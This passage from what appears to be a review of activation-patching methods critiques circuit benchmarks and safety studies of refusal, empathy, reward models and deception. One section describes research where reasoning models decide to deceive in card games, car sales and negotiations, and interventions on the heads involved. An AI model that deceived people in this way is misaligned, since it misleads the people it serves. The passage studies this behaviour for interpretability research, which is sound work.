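| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, colour questions | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
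| Gemma-2, colour questions | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, easy ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR rose in all six cases, so circuits favoured the right answer more strongly without the dropped connections. CMD got worse in four cases, and in Qwen-2.5 on the indirect object task it rose more than tenfold. The dropped connections apparently mattered there as a group, even though the sign of each was uncertain. A filter like this is useful for finding parts that reliably help, but the resulting circuit may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

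To improve CMD, Nikankin and colleagues fill a set share of the circuit with the components that have the highest positive scores and choose the rest by absolute value. In the four-component example, a share of 60%, rounded up to whole components, gives the mixed order and its CMD of 0.225. The best share varied between models and tasks, so they tuned it on validation prompts for each model and task.

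Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. In early experiments, the resulting circuits had much higher total scores than those from the greedy search but were hardly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores differ from the true importance of the connections. Interactions between connections could also explain it.

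The gains on test prompts were small. With the filter and the new search, CPR rose in four of six cases, by 0.6% to 11%, and fell in the other two. With the set share and the new search, CMD also improved in four cases, by at most 0.003.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that dropping inconsistent components has a regularising effect, keeping the circuit from depending on quirks of the training prompts. Their results table makes the entry look stronger than it was, because the baseline figures match MIB's results on the public test prompts, while the entry's figures come from the private ones. On the private prompts of the indirect object task, the entry's CPR was the same as the baseline's in GPT-2 small (1.89), slightly lower in Qwen-2.5 (1.71 against 1.73) and Gemma-2 (3.01 against 3.03), and clearly higher only in Llama-3.1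 (2.39 against 2.04). On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, about three times the baseline's 0.14.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged scores from three gradient methods and edge pruning, which trains a mask value between 0 and 1 for each connection. This raised mean CPR over three model-task pairs from 1.59 to 1.83 and left mean CMD at 0.03.

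A mask value has no sign, so Mondorf and colleagues had to assign one before averaging. They could either copy the sign from the integrated-gradient scores or use the sign of the gradient of a metric, such as KL divergence, with respect to the mask. With KL divergence, the gradient's sign doesn't show whether the connection favours the right answer. After tuning, they used copied signs for both Qwen-2.5 tasks and the gradient's sign for GPT-2 small. A reader looking for connections that oppose the right answer would therefore have to interpret the signs differently for different models.

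### How much scores vary between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a connection's score varies across prompts. They patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half of its mean. For attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean.

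If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2% of prompts give a score with the opposite sign to the mean when the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 16% do when the two are equal. A single prompt is thus weak evidence about the sign of a gradient estimate. An average over 100 prompts is much more reliable, because its standard error is only a tenth of the mean even when the standard deviation equals the mean. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in how much a connection does on different prompts.

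Even so, a circuit can change a great deal when the average effects hardly move, because a cut-off decides which connections it includes. Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.50 and 0.49, each with an independent standard error of 0.02, and the circuit has room for only one. Both effects are certainly positive, but the weaker connection would be selected in about 36% of samples.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change by rebuilding them from 100 bootstrap samples in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was higher with freshly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

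Surprisingly, the bootstrap samples gave the least overlap. They reuse the same prompts, so new data of the same size and kind should change the circuits at least as much. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the individual connections are to sampling noise. Differences between the datasets could also contribute, and one of the three tasks had no paraphrased version.

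The choice of method made a larger difference. Méloux and colleagues built circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement value. On the indirect object task, two of the circuits, with 6 and 9 connections, had an overlap of 0.071, or one shared connection. On the greater-than task, a circuit with 10 connections and another with 28 shared only 3.

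These extreme cases are weak evidence about good circuits, though. Each of the seven indirect object circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so none of them explained its behaviour well. Differences in circuit size also lower the Jaccard index. Even if the larger greater-than circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

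Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They add that counting all connections equally could hide a stable core when the less central connections change. Overlap also doesn't capture sign, because a connection can stay in a circuit ranked by absolute value while its score changes from positive to negative.

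### Stable circuits that are not specific

A stable circuit can still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, published in May 2026, examines this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and the indirect object task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP layers by gradient score. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

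With integrated gradients, these circuits were highly consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of the components on a prompt's own list belonged to the task's circuit. The study then set whole circuits to zero. The accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit differed by only 0.7 percentage points from the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits, so removing another task's circuit did about as much damage. The difference was 1.6 points when the study used mean values instead of zeros.

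The circuits of different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and much of that overlap consists of MLP layers. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, so a top-10% list contains 24 components. On average, between 20 and nearly 24 of these are MLP layers, depending on the task. Removing most of a model's MLP layers is likely to ruin almost any task, so the lack of specificity is partly a result of ranking whole MLP layers against single heads.

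When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used single MLP neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits were therefore specific to their tasks, but they were not consistent across prompts. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons in a prompt's own list were also in the task's circuit. The indirect object task was an exception to the first result, as removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Using learned features instead of neurons in Gemma-2-2B gave much the same trade-off between specificity and consistency.

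The study also repeated the analysis with relevance patching. The scores it gave heads and MLP layers had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with those from integrated gradients. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between integrated gradients circuits for different tasks. Relevance patching gave somewhat more specific circuits, with a difference of 5.4 points.

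The correlation of 0.36 compares the integrated-gradient scores with the absolute values of the relevance scores, so it doesn't measure whether their signs agree. The formulas also subtract activations in opposite orders (corrupted minus clean for integrated gradients, clean minus corrupted for relevance patching), so comparing signs requires reversing them in one set first.

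## Patching evidence in studies of refusal, deception and other safety behaviour

In the indirect object task, the correct answer is one name, the obvious mistake is another, and a small change to the sentence swaps them. Safety behaviours rarely offer such a clear contrast. A model can refuse a request in hundreds of ways and comply in many more, so there is no single pair of right and wrong tokens to compare. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and tone, so patching between them measures the effect of those differences too.

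Four studies published between November 2025 and September 2026 handle these problems in different ways:

- Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examine refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B after three kinds of training: on example answers, on answers with written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, look for the attention heads behind a decision to deceive in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.
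- Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, look for the layers behind empathy and bargaining in Llama-3.1-8B.
- *reward-lens* includes experiments on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models.

| Study | Run that receives the patch | Source of the new activations | Metric | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
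| Nguyen and colleagues | Harmful request | Harmless request | Refusal token against compliance token, normalised | Measured, for heads picked by gradient estimates |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Deceptive sentence | Honest sentence after the same text | Probability of the deceptive sentence | Measured, for groups of heads picked by gradient estimates |
| Chebrolu and colleagues | Corrupted prompt | Clean prompt | Desired word against undesired word | Gradient estimates only |
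| *reward-lens* | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Reward | Measured |

If we call the run that shows the behaviour clean, the empathy study uses denoising and the other three use noising.

### Pairs that change more than the behaviour

The empathy study shows how easily a prompt pair can fail to isolate the behaviour being studied. Chebrolu and colleagues used 64 short dialogues that stop just before a single word. In one example, a speaker says that floods destroyed entire villages, and the reply should continue with "devastating". In the misaligned example beside it, a speaker says that a child was killed in protests, and the listed word is "fine". Both remarks call for sympathy, and nothing in the second prompt makes "fine" a natural reply. The activations differ because one prompt is about floods and the other is about a death.

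The bargaining examples have the same problem. A buyer offers $120 for an item listed at $150, and the desired answer is "possible". Another buyer offers $250 for a $300 item, and the answer given is "impossible", although this buyer wants a smaller discount (17% against 20%). Two of the four examples listed under negotiation are about articles on crime and opportunity rather than bargaining.

Each dialogue's corrupted prompt was a neighbouring dialogue in the list. The highest-scoring layers were all between layers 2 and 4 of 32. For emotional support, layer 2 scored 3.84 and the next-highest layer scored 1.21. The paper concludes that the social traits originate in these layers. But early layers still largely encode which words the prompt contains, so patching them could produce high scores for almost any two prompts with different words. The scores are better evidence of where the prompts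 differ than of where the model produces empathy.

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, which at least differ in the property under study. They replaced the residual stream one layer at a time and found positive effects on refusal at the first layer in eight of their nine trained models. They take this as a sign that pre-training had already embedded concepts of harm. But a patch that early mostly changes which words the model receives, so it could affect refusal even if no concept of harm had formed by that layer.

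Merrill and Srivastava came closest to isolating the behaviour. They put models in five situations where deception would help them, including a bluffing card game, a used-car sale and a job negotiation, but did not ask them to deceive. At many points in the model's written reasoning, they kept the text so far, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They define the model as committing to deception at a sentence if adding that sentence raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. A majority of human readers predicted deception in 26.1% of examples when they saw only the text before that sentence, and in 78.7% when they also saw the sentence.

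For the patching experiment, they paired this sentence with an honest continuation of the same text, so the situation, topic and earlier reasoning are identical in both runs. The remaining weakness is in the labels. In a maze game, for example, any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, so some of the advice labelled deceptive may be bad navigation.

### Scoring more than one token

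Nguyen and colleagues reduce an answer to two tokens, the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. But the first token of an answer doesn't always distinguish refusal from compliance. In their examples from Llama, a refusal begins "I cannot provide" and a helpful answer begins "I would recommend", so both start with the same token.

Patching scores are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning. After training on reasoning, Gemma and Qwen wrote an assessment of the request before answering, and the study removed this text before classifying answers as refusals or compliance. In one Gemma example, the reasoning describes the request as harmful before the refusal starts. The model may therefore make much of its decision while writing its reasoning, and a score taken at the answer could miss the components that contributed to that decision.

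The study also divides each effect by the gap between the harmful and harmless runs, which assumes that the model treats the two requests differently. One Gemma model refused some of the harmless requests, and 18 of the 256 changed from refusal to compliance when the researchers repeated the run with the same settings. The gap may be close to zero for pairs like these, which would make the normalised effect unstable. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this as a source of variance.

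Merrill and Srivastava score the whole deceptive sentence instead. They feed it to the model word by word, average the log probabilities of its tokens, and compare the average with and without the patch:

reduction = 1 − exp(patched average − original average)

A reduction of 50% means that the typical token became half as probable. This compounds over a sentence of 20 tokens, so the probability of that exact sentence falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. But the model could still tell the same lie in other words, so the metric doesn't show whether the model became honest or only changed its phrasing.

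### Controls for wording

The wording problem makes the controls in the deception study especially important. Merrill and Srivastava ranked heads by attribution patching on the card game, then doubled the size of the group until it halved the typical token's probability. The resulting groups had between 8 and 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. They tested the same heads on new card games and in the other situations. When the honest sentence was too short, they extended it with more honest text, and matched the two texts token by token.

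The table gives the percentage reduction on new card games first and in the other situations second.

| Intervention | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, honest activations | 57.6 / 52.8 | 53.2 / 48.2 | 45.5 / 30.7 | 75.4 / 77.3 |
| Random heads | 10.4 / 12.6 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 27.9 / 28.8 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 12.4 / 12.8 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 25.2 / 31.4 |
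| Selected heads, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences | 32.5 / 18.7 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 67.1 / 69.1 |
| Selected heads, a "deceptive" direction added | 6.3 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 6.6 | 4.4 / 1.1 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. This is expected on the card game, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect there, so the other situations provide the better test.

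The fourth row is more troubling because activations from other deceptive sentences also made the target sentence much less likely. On the card game, this control produced 56% of the full effect in Qwen-7B and 89% in GPT-OSS-20B, so a large part of the effect doesn't require honest activations. Merrill and Srivastava recognise that this happens because the sentence's own activations suit its exact wording better than any replacement.

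They attribute the remaining difference to honest information. But the control activations also come from unrelated texts and are averaged over ten of them, while the honest activations come from a single continuation of the same text. A closer control would use a different deceptive sentence that continues the same text. Many of these could probably have come from the 50 sampled continuations.

For the last row, the researchers tested the sign of the supposed signal by adding the average difference between deceptive and honest activations to the selected heads. If the heads carried a general signal for deception, this should make a deceptive sentence more likely. On average it made the sentence less likely in all four models, though in Llama-8B the effect outside the card game was indistinguishable from zero. The wording problem may hide a small increase, but the result gives no positive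 evidence that the added direction represents deception.

None of the controls tests whether the same heads matter as much for sentences unrelated to deception. The study also patches the heads only as a group, so it doesn't establish the sign of any single head's effect. Its evidence supports the claim that a small group of heads helps to produce these particular sentences in several situations, but doesn't show that the heads are specialised for deception.

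A second experiment measured behaviour directly. In Qwen-7B, the researchers added the opposite direction, from deceptive to honest, to the selected heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. Across ten starting points in each situation, the average share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The drop is much smaller than one might expect from the sentence scores, but it doesn't depend on the wording of one sentence. The researchers consider the drop a lower bound, because the model could return to deception once the intervention ended.

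### Signs in the refusal and empathy studies

Nguyen and colleagues define a positive score to mean that a component supports refusal, and a negative score to mean that removing the component can promote refusal. They warn that a gradient estimate and a measured effect can have opposite signs, and they use the estimates only to choose which heads to measure. They could still miss a head if the estimate badly understates its effect.

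The paper attributes the opposite signs to gradient estimates showing direct effects and missing indirect ones. That can't be the reason, because a gradient also follows the paths through later components, but curvature can be. The paper's formulas could also produce opposite signs without any estimation error. Suppose the metric is the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, with a value of +4 on the harmful request and −4 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers the harmful run from +4 to +2, the normalised effect is (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = +0.25, while a perfect gradient estimate of the change is −2. The estimate must also be divided by the gap of −8 for the signs to agree, and the printed formula omits this step.

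The study also treats sign flips across many components as evidence that training changed how MLP layers interact with refusal. But flips caused by curvature or by the formulas would not be evidence of such a change.

The most prominent negative component is a head in layer 30 of Llama, two layers from the end. It scored −0.33 after training on example answers, −0.20 after training with reasoning, and −0.15 after training on answer pairs. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a suppressive effect that weakens. However, each score is a fraction of that model's gap in logit difference between harmful and harmless requests. If the gap grew from 6 to about 13, a head with a constant raw effect of −2 would also go from −0.33 to −0.15. Raw logit differences would show whether the head's effect itself weakened.

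Even the sign of the score doesn't establish what the head does. Like the late head in the character-counting study, it could be dampening whichever answer is ahead, which on these prompts is mostly refusal. Patching the head while the model answers a harmless request would test this, because a head that dampens the leading answer should work against compliance there.

In Gemma, all ten measured components (five MLP layers and five heads) scored between +0.24 and +0.47 after two of the three kinds of training. The study calls this redundant encoding, but noising tends to give redundant components low scores, as with the inputs to an OR gate. These ten scores add up to at least 2.4 times the whole gap, which fits components that depend on one another, or that oppose components outside the ten, better than it fits redundant ones.

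To test stability, Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times. The intervals for the top-ranked components excluded zero in every model. The order of the components was much less stable in some models, with an average rank correlation between the original and resampled rankings of 0.39 in one Gemma model and 0.93 in another. The intervals support the signs of the largest effects for this kind of prompt pair and this replacement, but resampling doesn't test whether another kind of harmless prompt would change those signs.

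Chebrolu and colleagues make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. They interpret negative scores as "opposing influence" and suggest that the late MLP layers partly suppress empathy and cooperative bargaining by default. Their scores can help choose which layers to test, but they don't support a claim about suppression. Every score is a gradient estimate from a single point, and the study reports no measured patches to check the signs. The prompt pairs differ mainly in topic, so even a correct negative sign could reflect how a layer handles topics such as floods or prices. The study also sums the head scores within each layer, so a layer with strong helpful and strong opposing heads can look unimportant because their scores cancel.

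### Direct contributions and measured effects in reward models

A reward model avoids the problem of many possible wordings, because its output is one number. It takes the final activation h at the last token, multiplies it by a fixed vector w and adds a constant:

reward = w · h + b

Since h is a sum, *reward-lens* multiplies each layer's output by w to find how much that layer contributes. It calls this attribution, which is easy to confuse with attribution patching. The calculation uses no gradient and gives only a component's direct contribution to the reward, not an estimate of what would happen if the component changed.

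The library's author compared these contributions with patching effects for 64 components (the attention and MLP parts of 32 layers). Both models scored a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same question, one pair for each of three qualities. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
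| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The correlations use absolute values, so they don't measure whether the signs agree. On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLP layers of Skywork had the largest direct contributions, with the final layer highest at 5.60, but their patching effects were close to zero. The first MLP layer had the largest patching effect, 30.31.

The paper attributes this to redundancy, saying that other paths can make up for a late layer but not an early one. That explanation doesn't work for the last MLP layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the result and multiplies it by w, so no later layer can compensate. If 5.60 is the difference between the two answers, replacing the layer's output at the last token should have changed the reward noticeably.

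A difference in answer length could be a simpler explanation for both the near-zero late effects and the large early ones. The library copies activations position by position and stops when the shorter text ends. If the dispreferred answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its own activation. The reward depends only on that token, so patching the final MLP layer at other positions has no effect. Patching the first layer can still affect the reward because it changes what every later layer receives.

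The large early effects may also reflect damage. The average gap between preferred and dispreferred answers on helpfulness was 6.4, so an effect of 30.31 is almost five times the size needed to remove a typical preference. Swapping the first layer's output between two different texts probably leaves the model with a jumble of both.

The paper is right that a direct contribution can't replace a measured effect, since the two are different quantities even in a simple linear circuit. But the size of the disagreement is uncertain because the paper relies on single pairs and mismatched lengths, and the result doesn't show how accurate gradient estimates are. The direct contributions have broader support, as the final MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of the three qualities, in both models. This is good evidence that the layer writes to the reward,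 though the preference it writes may come from earlier layers.

### Whether the located layer is the best place to intervene

Researchers often locate a behaviour in order to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a stored fact helps with editing it. The study compared the layers where denoising restored a fact with the layers where editing the weights changed it most successfully. The patching results did not help in choosing which layer to edit. In one variant of the editing task, patching scores were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better than the patching score did.

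The patching scores can still be correct, because an edit has to override an answer rather than restore it, and it may be able to do that from a different layer.

The refusal study contains a similar comparison for activations. To strengthen refusal, Nguyen and colleagues added a vector that points towards it, either to the five layers with the highest patching effects or to layers where activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 38.0% to 32.8% with the layers chosen by patching, and from 36.0% to 17.2% with the layers chosen by activation difference.

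In Qwen, after training on example answers, the shares fell from 31.2% to 20.4% and from 32.8% to 5.6%. With the more effective layers, accuracy on general knowledge questions also dropped from 59.0% to 30.0%, while it hardly changed with the layers chosen by patching. Which layers are best depends on whether the priority is changing the behaviour or leaving everything else unchanged.

The comparison is also slightly uneven. The layers chosen by patching are mostly later ones, where activations are larger, so an added vector of the same length changes them proportionally less. All of these figures come from single runs.

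Chebrolu and colleagues use their intervention to support their choice of layer. People rated the model's single replies 3.53 out of 5 when the researchers added an empathy vector at the selected layer, and 2.76 when they added it at every layer and position. But adding a vector at all 32 layers is a far stronger intervention and likely to disrupt the text. Adding the same vector at one other layer would be a better test of whether the location matters.

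In longer conversations, the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 with a prompt-only baseline to about 0.78 with the vector. It also reached about 0.78 in conversations without the vector, so this gain can't be attributed to the selected layer.

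## What a report of a patching result should state

In the refusal study, one head's negative score was closer to zero after some kinds of training. The study doesn't report raw logit differences, so a reader can't tell whether the head itself had weakened. Several groups have published advice that would prevent such omissions, but they disagree on parts of it.

### Where the advice conflicts

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible and using noise only when a prompt has no similar token of the right length to swap in. They favour the logit difference as a metric and advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda would still compute probability along with the other common metrics, and report them all in one table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. The two papers' advice differs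 little in practice, because another metric takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and probability does the most harm when it is the only metric reported.

The advice on prompts conflicts more. Mueller and colleagues fixed the corrupted prompts in MIB because the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, and methods can be compared fairly only if they use the same one. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the corruption and reporting how the circuit changes. Fixed pairs work for comparing methods, but a claim about a model should also hold for other reasonable pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest searching for components with a narrow change between prompts, then confirming the result on a wide range of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit handles.

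Méloux and colleagues, for example, varied the corruption by changing the strength of the noise. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was least consistent at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. But Zhang and Nanda warn against corrupting with noise, and trying several kinds of replacement prompt instead would avoid its problems.

Miller and colleagues think no replacement value is correct until the researcher has said what the circuit is supposed to do. They make an exception when the hypothesis determines the method. For example, a circuit described as a set of connections needs a test on connections. Zhang and Nanda's preference for ordinary prompts is compatible with this view if we treat it as a default. They based that preference only on denoising experiments, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

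Researchers disagree about whether patching alone can show that an activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use noising to test this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat necessity as a counterfactual claim (about what would have happened in this very case), which puts it on the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder, above associations and the effects of interventions. In their view, patching supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts, and claims of necessity also require a model of what stays fixed. They still recommend patching in both directions as a practical step.

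This seems too strict for a neural network. Researchers can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, and Méloux and colleagues point out that the effect for a given prompt and corruption can be computed exactly. But researchers can't tell from the rerun which replacement value should represent the component's absence, or whether other prompts would give the same result.

### Newer checklists

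*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about how a network performs the same computation. A third study found both partly right, but the methods used in the first two had made their results impossible to compare. The paper proposes a ten-step audit for patching studies. The steps include collecting the model version, code, prompts and random seeds, confirming that the corruption changes the behaviour, reproducing some of the results, repeating them with other metrics and prompts, and looking for negative or redundant components.

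In their invented example, a model labels patient descriptions as urgent or not. The study under audit scores components by the probability of "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference, several important components have effects near or below zero, and the auditors conclude that these components don't genuinely influence the decision.

A report should state both the change in a label's probability and the change in the logit difference between labels. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.45 and that of "non urgent" from 0.10 to 0.25. The logit difference falls from 1.10 to 0.59, because the odds of "urgent" over "non urgent" drop from 3 to 1.8. The component influences whether the model gives a label at all, which neither metric would show alone.

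Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for something different. They want any paper with a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress those assumptions, and explain what changes if they fail. For patching, they list three assumptions:

- The components under study account for all the causal pathways.
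- The patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway.
- The metric reflects the property of interest.

The first assumption matters for the claim "this is the circuit", but a researcher can show that one head has an effect without making that assumption. The list should therefore depend on the claim.

Lin and Liu found that none of ten papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders for that audit read only abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section.

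Joshi and colleagues instead examined wording, comparing 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. A typical case is a patching result described as "the circuit". The figure falls to 47% if such conventional phrases don't count. A language model did the main coding, with human checks on part of it, and hedged claims counted the same as unhedged ones. The result therefore reflects how a hurried reader might take the wording, and is little evidence of whether the findings are right.

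### The items

The table is based on this advice and on the errors that earlier experiments revealed. Items marked "Inferred" follow from those experiments rather than from a published recommendation.

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | The subtraction, written out, and what a positive score means | Taking a helpful component for a harmful one | Inferred |
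| Prompt pairs | All the pairs, and what differs within each | Crediting a component with a difference in topic or wording | Heimersheim and Nanda; Zhang and Nanda |
| Direction | Separate scores for noising and denoising | Missing inputs to an AND gate or an OR gate | Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Replacement | The value, the part of the model it replaces, and the token positions | Comparing scores that answer different questions | Miller and colleagues |
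| Raw values | The metric in the clean, corrupted and patched runs | Mistaking a change in the gap for a change in the component | Lan and colleagues |
| Both answers | The logit or log probability of each answer | Counting damage as support | Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Normalisation | The denominator, the order of averaging, and the treatment of gaps near zero | Letting a few nearly tied prompts decide the average or its sign | Miller and colleagues; treatment of small gaps inferred |
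| Spread | Variation across prompts and samples, and the share of prompts with each sign | Reporting an average that describes few of the prompts | Miller and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues; share of signs inferred |
| Selection | How the search chose the component, and its score on new prompts | Overstating the winner of a large search | Inferred |
| Estimates | A measured effect for every component the claim names | Reporting a wrong sign from a gradient | Inferred |
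| Controls | Scores for random components, and for the same component on another task | Mistaking general importance for a specific role | Lan and colleagues; other task inferred |
| Joint patching | The effect of patching the named components together | Adding up scores that overlap or interact | Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Other outcomes | The component's effect on prompts where the model gives the other answer | Taking a general dampener for an opponent of one answer | Inferred |

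A report should write out its sign convention, because conventions vary even among the sources of this advice. Méloux and colleagues subtract the clean metric from the patched one, and they note that common search methods subtract in the opposite order. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues define the logit difference as the corrupted prompt's answer minus the clean prompt's answer, the opposite of the usual order. This reversal cancels in their faithfulness score, which is a ratio, but it would reverse the sign of a raw effect.

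A report can just as easily leave the direction of the patch unclear. In Lan and colleagues' formula for a patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt and an arrow leads from the clean activation to the corrupted one. Taken literally, this patch would change nothing, because the run already contains the corrupted activation. The surrounding text makes clear that they mean denoising.

The item on selection draws on *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which treats a patching result as an average over a defined population of tests. If the researchers tried many components, that population includes how they chose them. The most extreme of a thousand scores is probably extreme partly by luck, so it should shrink on new prompts.

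*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests also patching unrelated states as controls. If these move the output about as much, the original score is weak evidence about the chosen component. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can help decide which gradient estimates to measure first.

### How much evidence each claim needs

Some claims don't need every item. The next table lists five claims like those papers make about a single score, with the evidence each would require. These requirements are inferred, though they agree with what Joshi and colleagues say about refusal.

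| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "This activation matters for this contrast." | A measured effect on stated prompt pairs, clearly larger than that of random components |
| "Its clean value works against the answer on these prompts." | The same sign in both directions and on most prompts, with the logits of both answers |
| "This component suppresses the answer." | Its output lowers that answer's own logit in unpatched runs, including on new prompts and on prompts where another answer leads |
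| "This is the circuit for the behaviour." | Joint patching, a test of what remains without the circuit, and a search for alternatives |
| "Removing it makes the model safer." | Full answers to harmful, adversarial and harmless requests with the component removed, plus a check on other abilities |

By Joshi and colleagues' standard, an intervention on refusal can support the statement "Intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions", but not the claims that this is the refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

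For circuits, *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A model with a backup circuit would fail the ablation test even if the description of the main circuit were correct. That failure would be a reason to look for the backup and ablate both.

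The claim about safety doesn't depend on the claims above it, because a behavioural test could show that removing a head improves safety even if nobody knows what the head does. If a head suppresses refusal on one set of prompts, it is still risky to conclude that removing it improves safety, since removal can do nothing useful, or do harm, on the prompts that matter.

### One score, reported twice

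The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a paper includes this passage: "Head 22.5 has a patching score of −0.3 on refusal. It suppresses refusal, so removing it should make the model safer."

Suppose the full report states that the clean prompts are harmful requests and the corrupted prompts are harmless ones with nearly the same wording, such as "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I groom my neighbour's dog?" The metric is the logit of a refusal token minus the logit of a compliance token. A positive score means the head's activation from the harmful request pushes the model towards refusal.

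The researchers found the head by estimating the effects of all 1,024 heads on 200 pairs. Its estimated effect was −0.36, and its measured effect on the same pairs was −0.35. They then measured its effect on 200 new pairs and on 300 jailbreak prompts, replacing the head's output at every token position. The mean in the table covers equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| Prompt | Activation of head 22.5 | Average logit difference |
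|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Its own | +4.0 |
| Harmful | From the matched harmless request | +6.4 |
| Harmful | Mean | +5.2 |
| Harmless | Its own | −4.0 |
| Harmless | From the matched harmful request | −6.4 |
| Harmless | Mean | −5.2 |
| Jailbreak | Its own | −1.0 |
| Jailbreak | Mean | −1.3 |

The gap between the harmful and harmless runs is 8. Noising gives (4.0 − 6.4)/8 = −0.30 and denoising gives (−6.4 + 4.0)/8 = −0.30. Both calculations average over the pairs before dividing. The raw noising effect is negative on 184 of the 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 across pairs. Dividing by the fixed gap of 8 gives a 95% interval of −0.33 to −0.27 for the noising score, so the sign in the original claim is correct.

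The individual logits change what the score means. When the harmless activation replaces the head's own in the harmful run, the refusal logit rises by 1.2 and the compliance logit falls by 1.2, both relative to the average over the vocabulary. Only half of the score comes from removing the head's own activation, which worked against refusal, and the other half comes from inserting an activation that works against compliance. Replacing the head's activation with the mean activation, which affects both answers equally, gives a noising score of (4.0 − 5.2)/8 = −0.15.

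The head therefore lowers refusal on harmful requests and compliance on harmless ones. It seems to dampen whichever answer is ahead. Two other results support this:

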